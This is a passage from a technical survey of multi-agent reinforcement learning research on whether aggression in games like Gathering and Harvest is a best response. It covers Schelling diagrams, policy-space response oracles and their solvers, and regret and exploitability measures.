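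Averaging can also hide a better policy. If one peaceful policy earns 10 against attackers and another earns 30, their average is 20, which is less than the aggressive policy's 25. Attacking would look better in the table, even though the second peaceful policy earns more.

### Twelve agents and a shared orchard

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) compared agents from the same environment, which removed the difference in training conditions. Twelve agents shared a map where apples grew back faster if other apples were nearby. An empty spot had a 10% chance per step of producing an apple if more than four apples were close by, a 1% chance with one or two, and no chance with none. Agents could therefore destroy a patch for the rest of the episode. A single hit from the beam removed an agent for 25 steps,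 again with no direct reward.

The group's behaviour changed three times as the agents learned:

- For about the first 900 episodes, apples were plentiful, firing brought no benefit, and the agents soon stopped doing it.
- The agents then became so good at collecting that they stripped the map. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples per episode as they had at the start, when they were moving at random.
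- From about episode 1,500, agents learned to remove rivals when apples were scarce, and later when they were more plentiful as well. With fewer agents in play, the apples recovered, and the total harvest rose slightly above its original level.

When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, agents often used up the apples before the episode ended. *Gossip Agents* (2026) summarises the result as showing that the resource lasts because agents exclude their competitors, not because they voluntarily hold back.

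Perolat and colleagues needed a different kind of table to measure whether firing increased an agent's payoff. Twelve agents that each use one of two policies can be arranged in 4,096 ways, but if the agents are interchangeable, only the number using each policy matters, which leaves 13 mixtures. The results fit on a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, which plots each policy's average payoff as a line against the number of other agents that are peaceful. Where the aggressive line is higher, an agent gets a higher average payoff by being aggressive.

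After 3,000 episodes of training, agents that used the beam earned more than agents that did not, no matter how many of the others were peaceful. The only equilibrium of this payoff table was for all twelve agents to use the beam. The group collected the most when five agents used it, but any of the other seven would have earned more by using it too.

This comparison is stronger evidence that aggression is beneficial than the Gathering tables are, because both kinds of agent faced the same shortage of apples. But the peaceful agents could not fire, so it shows only that having and using a beam was better than not having one. It does not include an agent that has a beam and fires it only at intruders, or only when apples are running out.

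The peaceful agents in this experiment over-harvested, so removing some of them helped the apples recover. The group's best mixture of five and seven therefore doesn't show that a shared orchard needs some aggression. Perolat and colleagues found that an agent on its own learned to harvest sustainably. If twelve agents had learned the same restraint, removing some of them might have been pointless.

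The averages also hide differences between aggressive agents. On maps where walls created areas with a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard an area could collect most of the apples. On one map with an especially productive area, the other agents never caught up. An average over all the agents that fire combines the guard's payoff with those of the agents it shuts out, even though firing might be a best response only for the guard.

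Finally, the diagrams count every apple equally, whereas training discounted later ones. An agent's choice could therefore look like a mistake in the diagrams but do well by the discounted measure used in training, or the reverse.

### Different ways to make a peaceful agent

More recent studies have drawn Schelling diagrams for similar games but differ in how they produce the peaceful or cooperative policies. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) trained ten agents with deep Q-networks in Harvest, a game much like the shared orchard. In one version, five agents earned 0.5 per apple and five earned 1.5. The researchers created cooperative agents by preventing them from firing or picking apples where few were left.

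Unrestricted agents of both types earned more than cooperative ones. Because the cooperative agents were restricted in both picking apples and firing, the result does not show how much of the difference came from firing. An agent that picked apples freely but never fired might have done just as well as one that did both.

Demir and colleagues also found that the agents with the lower reward per apple fired more. This is hard to explain as a difference in best responses, because multiplying all of an agent's rewards by the same positive number keeps its payoffs in the same order and so does not change its best response to the same opponents. The extra firing may come from the way reward size affects learning, which would make it a training artifact for at least one of the two types. The agents may instead have reached an unequal equilibrium, in which some fire more and others do better by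 firing less. Measuring each type's regret separately would help decide between these explanations.

Two studies of a related game, Commons Harvest, reached different conclusions about which behavior earns more reward. In both, the uncooperative agents harmed others mainly by taking the last apples in a patch, which then never grew back. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) used groups of seven agents. The uncooperative agents had learned from their own reward alone, while the cooperative agents had kept about 29% of their own reward during training and shared the rest equally among the others. Over 225 episodes for each mixture of the two policies, the uncooperative policy earned more however many of the other agents cooperated, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

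In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained their cooperative agents on the whole group's reward. In all three versions of their game, an agent earned more reward by over-harvesting when some of the others did so, but more by cooperating when everyone else cooperated, as in a Stag Hunt. In the version without walls, one uncooperative agent was enough to cut the others' rewards severely. The two studies used different maps and different training rewards, either of which could explain the disagreement. A result from one set of cooperative policies may not hold for another, even in games with nearly the same rules.

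Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) drew such diagrams in *OpenSocialJax* without training any policies. They told each of five copies of the language model GPT-6-Luna to care either about the whole group or only about its own score. In a harvesting game, the self-interested copies earned more whatever the others did. In a second game, apples grew only if someone cleaned a river. A copy earned more by being self-interested when the other four were cooperative, but more by cooperating when none of them was, which is the pattern of Chicken. Each copy decided how to follow its instruction, so the diagrams compare the effects of two instructions rather than two fixed levels of aggression.

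### A selfish policy that did not pay

The same method also revealed a training artifact when Willis and colleagues applied it to Externality Mushrooms, a game in which five agents eat mushrooms of several colours. A red mushroom gives 1 point to the agent that eats it, and a green one gives 2 points divided equally among all the agents. Eating either kind makes more of the same colour grow.

With five agents, a green mushroom immediately gives the eater 0.4 points, while a red one gives 1. But eating a green mushroom also leads to more green mushrooms, and the eater gets another 0.4 points whenever anyone eats one of those. Agents that trained in groups of five from the start ate almost only red mushrooms. Willis and colleagues trained other agents alone at first, when a green mushroom was worth the full 2 points to the eater, and then added more agents one at a time. These agents kept eating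 green mushrooms in the full group.

When the researchers mixed the two kinds of agent, those that ate a larger share of green mushrooms generally earned more. An agent in the red-eating group would have earned more by switching even if the others had not, so its selfish policy was not a best response. The learning algorithm had failed to connect eating a green mushroom with rewards that arrived many steps later.

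The result shows how a policy that is not a best response can survive long training. It does not show that firing in Gathering is a mistake, because eating red mushrooms is selfish but not an attack. A table made only from agents trained in full groups would have contained no green-eating policy, so it would not have shown that the red-eating agents could do better.

### Sharing the map without firing

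*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) describes a policy missing from the 2017 Gathering tables. Language models wrote programs to play a ten-agent version of Gathering and revised them after seeing the results. One program assigned each part of the map to the agent that could reach it soonest, and its agents never fired. Another divided the map into fixed strips, but its agents also chased and shot at rivals. It collected fewer apples, partly because fighting took up time.

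With the most successful set of programs, the ten agents together collected an average of 4.59 apples per step, or about 459 each in a 1,000-step episode. The map had about 120 places where apples grew, each producing at most one every 25 steps, so the maximum was about 4.8 per step. A simple Q-learning program collected 0.77 per step. The written programs had access to the entire map, while the Q-learning program used only a short list of features, so the comparison is not a fair test of learning ability.

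These groups were already collecting nearly everything the map could produce, so aggression could hardly have increased their total, but it could still have given one agent a larger share. Gallego had all ten agents run the same program in every test, so the results do not include the payoff of a lone attacker among nine agents that never fire. If that attacker could collect more than about 459 apples, peaceful sharing would be good for the group but not a best response.

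## Adding trained best responses to the table

A table built only from existing policies may omit the policy that matters most, such as one that dodges attackers in Gathering or one that attacks a group sharing its apples peacefully. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) finds missing policies by training them. An "oracle" is any method that supplies a best response, usually reinforcement learning. Schvartzman and Wellman used reinforcement learning to add strategies to an empirical game in 2009, and in 2017 Lanctot and colleagues unified this idea with several older methods in the PSRO framework.

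### How the table grows

PSRO repeats a short cycle:

1. Start with at least one policy for each player, often one that acts at random.
2. Simulate every combination of policies and enter the average payoffs in a table.
3. Calculate a meta-strategy from the table, which gives each policy a probability.
4. Train a new policy for each player. Before each training episode, draw the opponents' policies using those probabilities, and keep them fixed.
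5. Add the new policies to the table, simulate the missing combinations, and return to step 3.

The opponents do not learn during step 4, which removes one source of training artifacts. The agent still does not observe which opponent it has drawn, so it may have to infer this as it plays.

Suppose the full game contains only Peace, Attack and Guard, with the same payoffs as before, and the table starts with Peace alone. The best response to Peace is Attack, which earns 4 instead of 3. Once Attack is added, the equilibrium is mutual attack, and the best response to Attack is Guard, which earns 1.5 instead of 1. Once Guard is added, mutual Guard is an equilibrium, and no policy earns more than 3 against Guard, so the run ends.

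Attack was a best response when it was added to the table. The meta-strategy then put all its weight on attack for one round and none in the next. A researcher who stopped the run one round early would have reported mutual attack as the equilibrium.

Filling the table takes a lot of computation when there are many players. In the shared orchard with twelve interchangeable agents, the number of possible mixtures grows from 13 with two policies to 293,930 with ten. Most PSRO experiments therefore have two players.

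### Choosing the opponents

The rule that turns the table into a meta-strategy is a meta-strategy solver. With different solvers, PSRO becomes equivalent to different older methods.

| Weights in the meta-strategy | Equivalent method | Result when the run starts from Peace |
|---|---|---|
| All on the newest finished policy | Iterated best response | Trains Attack, then Guard, and then either stays at Guard or returns to Peace and starts again, since both earn 3 against Guard |
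| Equal for every policy trained so far | Fictitious play | Trains Attack at first and Guard later, so Attack's share shrinks gradually |
| A Nash equilibrium of a two-player table | Double oracle | Trains Attack, then Guard, and stops with no weight on Attack |

Independent reinforcement learning is also a special case, which puts all the weight on the policy that the opponent is still training. Leibo and colleagues trained their Gathering agents this way.

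Under fictitious play, Attack is the best response first to Peace and then to an even mixture of Peace and Attack, where it earns 2.5 and Guard earns 2.25. The two tie at 2 in the third round, and Guard earns more in every later round. If the tie goes to Guard, two of the first 20 policies are copies of Attack, so Attack has a weight of 10% even though no equilibrium contains it. With this solver, an aggressive policy's weight depends on how often training has produced it, so the weight is poor evidence of whether the policy is still a best response.

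Double oracle has a different weakness. Lanctot and colleagues point out that its new policies can overfit to one equilibrium, because they are not trained against policies outside it. Their alternative, projected replicator dynamics, increases the share of policies that earn more than average, but keeps every share at or above a constant γ divided by the number of policies. In their tests on Leduc poker, γ = 0.4 gave the lowest regret. With 20 policies in the table, this would give each one a share of at least 2%.

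In the Guard example, a minimum weight on Attack breaks the tie between Peace and Guard, because Guard does better whenever the opponent might attack. New policies would therefore keep their defences even after attacking was no longer worthwhile. But a 2% weight on an aggressive policy would not be evidence that the policy is worthwhile, since the solver gives every policy at least that much.

### What exact and approximate responses guarantee

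In a two-player game with a finite number of policies, double oracle always ends at an equilibrium of the full game if the payoffs and best responses are exact. The table grows in each round where a player can gain by switching to a policy outside it. Because the table can grow only a finite number of times, the run eventually reaches a round where neither player can gain this way. Both players then have zero regret in the full game, and the run stops. In the worst case, as in Rock-Paper-Scissors, this happens only after every policy has been added.

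The guarantee covers one equilibrium, and there may be others. In Stag Hunt, a run that starts from Peace stops at once, and so does a run that starts from Attack. Each run correctly finds one equilibrium but misses the other.

Reinforcement learning finds only approximate best responses. If researchers knew that every new policy earned within ε of the best possible payoff, a round that found no improvement would show that each player's regret was at most ε. In a large game they don't know ε, so such a round may mean only that the algorithm failed to find an improvement that exists. If it failed to find Guard, for example, the run would stop at mutual attack, although each agent could still gain 0.5. The same kind of algorithm produces both the original aggression and the alternatives to it, so PSRO can repeat the learning failure it is meant to detect.

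Leduc poker is small enough to compute exact best responses, so Lanctot and colleagues could measure this error using NashConv, the sum of the players' regrets. PSRO reduced NashConv quickly at first but then levelled off. Neural fictitious self-play, which learns an average of its own past behaviour, reached a lower value later in training. PSRO still did better against fixed, weaker opponents, even though its policies ended up further from equilibrium.

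### Laser tag and skill that depends on the partner

Lanctot and colleagues also tested how well learned policies perform against unfamiliar opponents. In their laser tag game, two agents move around a small map and see only the area near them. An agent that hits the other twice with its beam earns 1 point and sends the other back to a starting point. The agent that was hit loses no points.

Lanctot et al. (2017) trained pairs of agents several times, changing only the random seed. They then played the first agent from each run against the second agent from every run, and compared the scores of pairs that had trained together with those of pairs that had not. They call agents' dependence on their training partners joint-policy correlation. If D is the average score of pairs that trained together and O is the average score of the other pairs, the proportional loss is (D − O)/D.

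They compared independent learning with a parallel version of PSRO called deep cognitive hierarchies. This method fixes the number of levels in advance (ten here) and simultaneously trains one policy per level for each player. Each policy trains against a mixture of opponents from its own level and below. This is faster than ordinary PSRO but less exact, because the training processes use slightly outdated copies of one another's policies.

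| Map | Independent: same run | Independent: different runs | Loss | PSRO variant: same run | PSRO variant: different runs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% | 28.20 | 26.63 | 5.5% |
| Small3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% | 27.00 | 23.45 | 8.2% |
| Small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% | 18.72 | 15.90 | 15.0% |

For Small3, the losses calculated from the published average scores are 60.7% and 13.1%, which do not match the published percentages. The improvement is large with either set of figures.

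Adding levels reduced the loss, with diminishing returns. On Small4, the loss was 24.6% with three levels, 15.6% with five and 15.0% with ten. Using only the top-level policy instead of the mixture increased the loss to 14.7% on Small2 and 27.0% on Small3, but reduced it to 11.8% on Small4.

Each score is the sum of both agents' rewards, which equals the total number of successful tags. Agents trained in separate runs therefore tagged each other much less often than agents trained together. Much of what independent learners learned about tagging was specific to how one opponent moved.

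The experiment does not test whether aggression brings more reward than peaceful play, because the rules reward every tag and the comparison includes no peaceful policy. The loss also differs from regret. Two agents could be best responses to each other and still do badly against unfamiliar opponents. A policy that scores equally well against every tested opponent could still score lower than some untried policy.

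Lanctot and colleagues also ran a version of Gathering in which agents could not tag each other. Pairs from different runs scored 146.89, almost the same as the 147.34 for pairs that had trained together. They suggest this is because the agents had little need to coordinate. Because this version had no tagging, the result provides no evidence about the aggression in the earlier Gathering experiments.

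### PSRO in a version of Gathering with a beam

Smith, Anthony and Wellman (2021), in *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response*, ran PSRO in a Gathering game that allowed attacks. The game's rules for regrowing apples and removing agents are much like those of the shared orchard. One map had a single dense grove, and a larger one had many scattered groves.

Smith and colleagues wanted to reduce the amount of training required. To compare methods, they needed a measure of regret that did not depend only on the policies each run had found, since a run can have zero regret against its own policies just because it never found a better one. They therefore let players switch to any policy from their own run or from a held-out set of six policies (nine on the larger map) taken from separate PSRO runs. This makes the comparison fairer, but the measured regret is still only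 a lower bound. They usually simulated each combination of policies for 30 episodes, so the payoffs also contained sampling error.

Mixed-Oracles, one of two tested changes to PSRO, trains a response to each new opponent policy separately, then averages the responses' estimates of each action's value. On the small map, it converged in about half as many rounds as standard PSRO, used a quarter as much simulation, and had about 30% less regret.

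Mixed-Opponents instead combines the opponents into a single policy and trains against that. After 25 rounds it had half the regret of standard PSRO, and it later came close to zero regret. The paper's text and figure caption give different maps for this experiment. With three players on the larger map, it found solutions about as good as standard PSRO's in half the time.

Combining opponents by averaging their action values could distort a test of aggression. Suppose one opponent values firing at 5 and collecting at 4, so it fires, while another values firing at 1 and collecting at 4, so it collects. The averages are 3 for firing and 4 for collecting, so the combined opponent never fires, even though one of the two real opponents would. A policy trained against the combined opponent would get no practice at dodging.

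Smith and colleagues do not report how often their policies fired. The final mixture could have low regret whether it was peaceful or aggressive, so the experiment does not show whether firing was a best response.

The original code for Smith and colleagues' simulator allowed two agents to remove each other in the same step. This led to solutions in which the agents kept removing each other and neither collected anything. Smith and colleagues treated simultaneous removal as an error and changed the code. The deadlock could have been an equilibrium, though, unless an agent could do better by dodging. An agent that stopped firing might still have collected nothing, because its rival could keep removing it. They don't report the regret of those solutions, which would show whether they were equilibria.

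### How to read a run for aggression

No published PSRO run appears to have tracked how aggressive each new policy was, so the experiment described here is only a proposal.

The aggression score could be the rate of fire, which Leibo and colleagues used. The simulations that fill the payoff table can also record how often each policy fires at each opponent, which gives a second table with the same rows and columns. This second table is more informative than one average per policy, because a policy that fires only in retaliation scores zero against peaceful opponents and high against attackers.

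Let σ(i) be the weight of policy i in the meta-strategy, and a(i, j) the rate at which i fires at j. In a symmetric two-player game, the average rate of fire is the sum of σ(i)σ(j)a(i, j) over all i and j. Suppose 90% of the weight is on a retaliating policy, which fires 5 times per 100 steps at attackers and never at other retaliators. The other 10% is on an attacker that fires 10 times per 100 steps at every opponent. The retaliator contributes 0.45 shots per 100 steps to the average and the attacker contributes 1, so nearly a third of the 1.45 shots are retaliation.

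In each round, researchers would record how often the new policy fired against the opponents it trained on, how much it gained over the existing policies, and how much weight it received when they solved the table again. They would start some runs from peaceful policies and others from aggressive ones.

| Pattern | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Aggressive policies join a peaceful run and keep their weight | Aggression is part of the equilibrium that the run found |
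| Aggressive policies join and later lose their weight | Aggression paid against an earlier population but not against the later one |
| A less aggressive policy earns more against the aggressive starting policies | The starting policies were not best responses to each other |
| Peaceful runs stay peaceful, aggressive runs stay aggressive, and both have low regret | The game may have two equilibria, as Stag Hunt does |

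The number of aggressive policies in the table is a poor guide to how much weight aggression has in the equilibrium. In *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, Wang, Ma and Wellman (2022) suggest that many of the later policies that double oracle adds in poker exploit the current equilibrium well but are weak in general. Such policies still belong in the table, because they rule out solutions that are easy to exploit. Similarly, a table could contain many attackers that have no weight in its equilibrium but are the reason the other policies keep a defence.

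When a game has several equilibria, the one that double oracle finds depends almost entirely on its starting policies and how it breaks ties (Wang and Wellman, 2024, *Generalized Response Objectives for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*).

Wang and Wellman also changed the training objective for new policies. In a bargaining game, ordinary PSRO led to equilibria in which the two players earned a total of 9.21 on average. When new policies were trained with a weight of 0.8 on their own payoff and 0.2 on the other player's, the total rose to 12.68. These outcomes were still close to equilibrium for selfish players, since new policies trained to find a profitable switch gained only around 0.01.

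They repeated the comparison in a network-security game with 125 pretrained strategies, in which an attacker tries to reach target computers and a defender tries to stop it. With the ordinary objective, the attacker earned 27.50 and the defender −56.67. When new policies were also trained to reduce the other player's payoff, the attacker earned 84.98 and the defender −84.91. When new policies were instead trained to give some weight to the other player's payoff, the attacker earned 53.43 and the defender −13.43, both better than under the ordinary objective.

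Researchers could produce a wider range of policies by training three in each round: one to maximize its own payoff, one to also harm its opponent, and one to also help its opponent. The payoff table would still have to contain each agent's own payoff, because the question is whether harming others increases it.

### Comparing runs and solvers

Running the same experiment with several solvers would show whether the result depends on how PSRO chooses opponents. The final comparison should then apply one solver to all the tables. For example, if two runs end with the same table of Peace, Attack and Guard, equal weights put a third of the probability on Attack, while a Nash equilibrium puts none on it. Describing each run with its own solver would make one look more aggressive than the other.

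Wang and colleagues found that earlier studies had often made this kind of comparison when measuring regret. In one of their examples, fictitious play appeared to improve faster than double oracle in the first rounds, although both had added the same policies. In one round, fictitious play added no new policy, but its regret still fell because the weights had changed.

In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had a language model write and revise two separate solvers for PSRO, one for choosing training opponents and one for calculating the final strategy. The resulting algorithm was consistently competitive with the best human-designed ones across 18 games, including versions of poker and Battleship. The researchers used exact best responses and payoffs, so training noise could not cause differences between solvers.

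Where feasible, Wang and colleagues recommend finding the mixture of listed policies with the lowest regret in the full game. This minimum regret never rises as the table grows, whereas the regret of the table's equilibrium can. Finding the mixture requires many best responses, which usually take too much computation with neural networks.

Pooling the policies from every run takes less compute than training best responses, and it lets peaceful policies from one run meet aggressive policies from another. Pooling could reveal a profitable switch that no single run had found, but it can also rank the solvers wrongly. In a poker test by Wang and colleagues, fictitious play had higher true regret than the alternatives but lower regret when players could switch only to pooled policies. If peaceful runs happened to produce weak attackers, the pool would also make peace look more stable than it is.

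### Training several responses from the same experience

The full design would take a lot of computation. Two starting points, three solvers and five random seeds make 30 runs. If each run adds 20 policies, and each policy trains for 40 million steps, as the original Gathering agents did, the total is 24 billion training steps.

*Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek, 2026) presents a method that needs fewer training episodes because players share data. Standard PSRO runs separate training episodes for each player's new policy. The new method records one set of episodes in which everyone follows the current meta-strategy, then trains all the new policies from those recordings. With two players, this halves the number of episodes. In a symmetric game like Gathering, one new policy can already serve both players,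 so the reduction would be smaller.

The recordings may not contain the behaviour that a better policy would need. In Kuhn poker, a very small game, the basic method stayed close to standard PSRO. In the larger Leduc poker, the basic method stopped improving while standard PSRO kept reducing regret.

Bighashdel and colleagues improved the data by making players depart from the meta-strategy with probability δ at each decision. Random departures worked best at δ = 0.1, and above 0.4 they gave worse results than no exploration. In the best version, players instead spent half the time following the policy currently in training. This version came close to standard PSRO in Leduc poker with half the training episodes, and replacing every tenth round with ordinary training closed most of the remaining gap.

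Their theoretical guarantee covers only two-player zero-sum games. If R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible payoffs, and each new policy is within ε of the best response to the exploring opponents, the final regret is at most ε + 2Rδ. At δ = 0.5 the second term equals R, the most that anyone could gain, so the bound is uninformative for the version that worked best. The proof also assumes that exploration changes the mixture of whole policies only slightly. In the actual method, players may explore at every step, and over a long episode this can add up to a much larger change. The evidence for the method is therefore mainly experimental.

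In Gathering, missing data could bias the test in either direction. If the current policies are peaceful, the recordings contain few attacks, and the agent may never learn that attacking would increase its reward. If the current policies are aggressive, the recordings may contain few examples of dodging or holding fire. With δ = 0.1 and eight actions, random exploration adds only about 12 shots in a 1,000-step episode, and few would hit anyone. Before accepting peace or aggression as a best response, researchers would need at least one round of ordinary training, in which the agent acts in the game and learns from the results.

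The experiments also included three games with continuous movement, one of them a chase between a runner and two pursuers. Bighashdel and colleagues estimated regret in these games by training three new responses for each side, with more training, and keeping the best. Standard PSRO and the best shared-data version had similar regret, and both had less than agents trained independently. This suggests independent learners can be further from best responses than PSRO policies. Because pursuit is part of the chase game, its results do not show whether the independent learners' aggression was a mistake.

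### Responses written as programs

A trained neural network comes with no explanation of why it fires. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the network with a program written by a language model. In each round, the model receives the rules of the game and either the current opponents' code or a description of it, and writes a program to beat them. In some versions, the model then revises the program based on how well it scored.

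The experiments used Gemini 2.5 Pro on repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors and repeated Leduc poker. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, the final mixture played 43 hand-written programs in matches of 1,000 throws. The most robust version, which used an evolutionary search to improve its code, lost an average of 25 points in its worst matchup, compared with 423 for PSRO with neural networks. In poker, the corresponding losses were 4.4 and 58.4 over 100 hands, but against only three opponents.

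When the model wrote each Rock-Paper-Scissors program in one attempt, the worst loss was 67 with a description of the opponents and 614 without one. Asking for a generally good program is therefore a poor substitute for asking for a best response to these opponents.

The code of one of the poker programs showed that it estimated how likely its opponent was to fold and used this estimate to calculate the value of raising. The program learned to raise with any hand against an opponent that always folded, but it stopped bluffing and raised only with strong hands against one that always called.

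In Gathering, similar code could show whether a program fires at anyone in range, only at agents that have fired first, or only when apples are scarce. Researchers could remove the firing rule and play the edited program against the same opponents. If its payoff rose, the rule was a mistake against those opponents. A lower payoff would mean that firing helped the program, although a different peaceful program might still earn more. Researchers would also need to measure how often the program fires, since the condition that triggers it may almost never occur.

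Writing a response as readable code does not bring it closer to the best response. A language model may fail to write a profitable attack because it tends to produce strategies that are common in its training data. Hennes and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the model and the prompt, and that it is unclear whether the method would work in games with much more complex observations. Both of their games were zero-sum, so players never had a choice between mutual peace and exploitation.

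The prompt must also ask for a best response to opponents whose programs are fixed. Gallego instead told the model that every agent would run the same program. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), which builds on that work, describes the resulting cooperation as joint optimisation rather than an equilibrium between self-interested agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program should choose peace if every agent will run it, but attack if its opponents are peaceful and their code will not change.

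## Searching for a deviation that pays more than aggression

PSRO trains best responses over many rounds, but researchers can use a single round to test whether an aggressive policy is a best response. They freeze the other agents, train one new agent against them for reward alone, and check whether it earns more than the aggressive agent did. Game theorists call this change in one player's policy a deviation.

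### The direct test

Suppose two agents trained together in Gathering and both fire often. The test replaces one of them:

1. Freeze the other agent's policy. It can still react during an episode, for example by shooting back, but it no longer learns.
2. Play the original agent against it for many episodes, and record the original's average reward and rate of fire.
3. Train a new agent in the original's place, with the same rewards and the same discounting.
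4. Freeze the new agent too, and record the same two averages over fresh episodes.

A frozen opponent is part of the environment. Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) point out in *Approximate Exploitability* that ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning then applies, and that the optimal policy is an exact best response to that opponent.

The test needs both the average reward and the average firing rate, because a policy that earns more may be no less aggressive. Suppose the original agent collects 25 apples and fires 10 times per 100 steps. If a new agent collects 30 apples and fires twice, the original would have earned more by being less aggressive. If the new agent fires 12 times instead, its higher reward doesn't show this. Training another agent with its beam disabled shows how much an agent can earn without firing.

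The frozen opponent must also choose its actions the way it did originally. *PokaiTrainer* (2026) describes an agent for competitive Pokémon battles that calculates a probability for each action. When the agent drew its actions from those probabilities, an opponent that knew them gained an average of 0.0004 per decision by choosing its best reply, on a payoff scale from −1 to 1. The gain rose to 0.117 when the agent always took its most likely action. The Gathering agents still acted at random a tenth of the time at the end of training, so removing that randomness from a frozen opponent could change which reply is best.

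### Regret and NashConv

Let π be the combination of policies that the players use, π₋ᵢ the policies of everyone except player i, and uᵢ the payoff of player i. Then

regretᵢ(π) = max over π′ᵢ of uᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(π)

NashConv(π) = regret₁(π) + regret₂(π) + … + regretₙ(π)

NashConv is never negative, and it is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. In Chicken, the possible pairs of policies give these values:

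| Policies | Payoffs | Regrets | NashConv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both peaceful | 3 and 3 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| Both attack | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| One attacks, the other is peaceful | 4 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

Mutual peace and mutual attack have the same NashConv, although a peaceful agent would gain by attacking and an attacker would gain by stopping. Readers of a study that reports only NashConv therefore cannot tell whether the better policy is more or less aggressive.

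Papers also use "exploitability" for different summaries of regret. Timbers and colleagues use it for NashConv divided by the number of players. Martin and Sandholm (2023), in *ApproxED*, use it for NashConv itself, and *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses it for the largest single regret. If one player's regret is 3 and the other's is 1, the exploitability under these definitions is 2, 4 and 3, respectively.

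### When regret and exploitability differ

A policy's exploitability is how well a worst-case opponent can do against it, while its regret is how much better its owner could do by switching to another policy. An attacker in Chicken can have high regret but low exploitability.

Attack is not a best response to itself. The best response is to yield, which earns the opponent 1 and the attacker 4. Peace is much easier to exploit, because the best response to it is to attack, which earns the opponent 4 and the peaceful agent only 1. The peaceful agent still has no regret, since fighting back would earn it 0. Finding that no opponent can do well against an aggressive policy is therefore not evidence that the aggression is a best response.

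In two-player zero-sum games, the two measures have the same total across both players. The players' current payoffs cancel, so NashConv equals the total that each player's best response would earn against the other's current policy. Suppose one player always plays Rock, the other always plays Scissors, and a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. The Rock player has no regret, while the Scissors player could gain 2 by switching to Paper, so NashConv is 2. The best responses to Rock and to Scissors each earn 1, which also adds up to 2. The measures still differ for individual players, since the Rock player has zero regret but an opponent could win every game against it. In Chicken, even the totals differ. When one agent attacks a peaceful one, NashConv is 0, but the best responses to their two policies earn 1 and 4.

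A deviation may also help or harm the agent that does not deviate. *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (2025) trains a best response for each player, then records the player's gain and the change in the other agent's payoff. In Chicken, when both agents are attacking, one that stops raises its own payoff by 1 and its rival's by 4. A test of aggression should record both changes, because a deviation that benefits everyone is easier to encourage than one that only changes who wins.

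### Learning to beat a strong player

In a small enough game, researchers can calculate the best response exactly. *NashDreamer* (2026) does this by computing the trained network's policy in every situation a player could face, then working backwards through the game tree. Gathering and most other games with trained agents have far too many situations for this, so researchers have to search for a good response.

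Poker researchers had long used local best response, which looks a few moves ahead and estimates the rest with a simple rule. Timbers and colleagues replaced that simple rule with a neural network and searched further. Their method requires access to the frozen opponent's policy. At each decision, it uses Bayes' rule to infer the opponent's likely hidden cards from how that policy would have played them. It samples one possibility, simulates how play might continue, and uses the network to estimate the result where the simulation stops. After many simulations, it picks an action, favouring those the search tried most often. The network then learns from the finished games.

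The first tests used cases where the right answer was known. Against opponents that acted at random, the method earned between 90% and 100% of the best possible reward in a dozen games. For more sophisticated opponents in seven small games, it recovered between 94.9% and 99.9% of the exact NashConv. Local best response could do much worse. For a random player in limit Texas hold 'em, the exact NashConv is 8.80 big blinds per hand (a big blind is a standard forced bet). The new method found 7.96 big blinds, and local best response found 5.69.

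They then tested two versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing itself, on Go. The stronger version won about 77% of games against the weaker one. But the trained opponent won about 40% of its games against the stronger version and only 20% against the weaker one, so the stronger version appeared easier to exploit.

A copy of AlphaZero would win half its games against the original, so an opponent that wins 20% or 40% has not found a profitable deviation. Based on those win rates alone, AlphaZero's regret could have been zero. Timbers and colleagues then changed the training schedule so that the opponent first trained against an AlphaZero that simulated one continuation per move, then 10, and so on up to the full 800. The opponent's win rate rose to about 90%, revealing a weakness that the earlier search had missed.

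Other trained policies have proved similarly vulnerable. In *FightLadder* (2024), a set of fighting video games, researchers froze policies trained by several methods, including PSRO, and trained a new opponent against each. Each new opponent eventually won more than half its matches. Most policies trained against varied opponents were harder to exploit than those trained only against the built-in computer fighter, but no policy was close to an equilibrium.

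Measured exploitability often falls as the target trains for longer. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) froze an agent for Liar's Poker, a bluffing game, at different points in its training. New opponents earned about 1.0 per round against an early version and about 0.25 against later ones. The later versions may have had fewer weaknesses, or ones that were harder for the same search to find.

Go, fighting games and Liar's Poker have no peaceful option, so these results show how well the search works but not when aggression is a best response. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* comes closer by searching for profitable deviations in eight benchmarks, including Harvest and Stag Hunt. If the estimated NashConv exceeds 0.05, the original agents train for up to 25% longer. The paper treats this as a rule of thumb and says a limited search on noisy payoffs cannot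 certify an equilibrium.

### Making a null result informative

Searching for a better policy by training one gives only a lower bound on regret, as a payoff table does. If the search finds no improvement, the aggressive policy may be a best response, or the search may have been too weak to find a better one.

Testing the search where a better policy is known to exist helps to tell these apart. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) calculates the most that any player could win against each of several simple poker opponents, then reports a trained agent's winnings as a fraction of that maximum. To apply this to aggression, researchers could write a policy like Guard, which earns 1.5 against the frozen attacker when the original policy earns 1, and then run the search without giving it Guard. If the search finds a policy that earns 1.4, it can discover most of an improvement that size. If it never finds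 one that earns more than 1, a failed search is weak evidence that no better policy exists.

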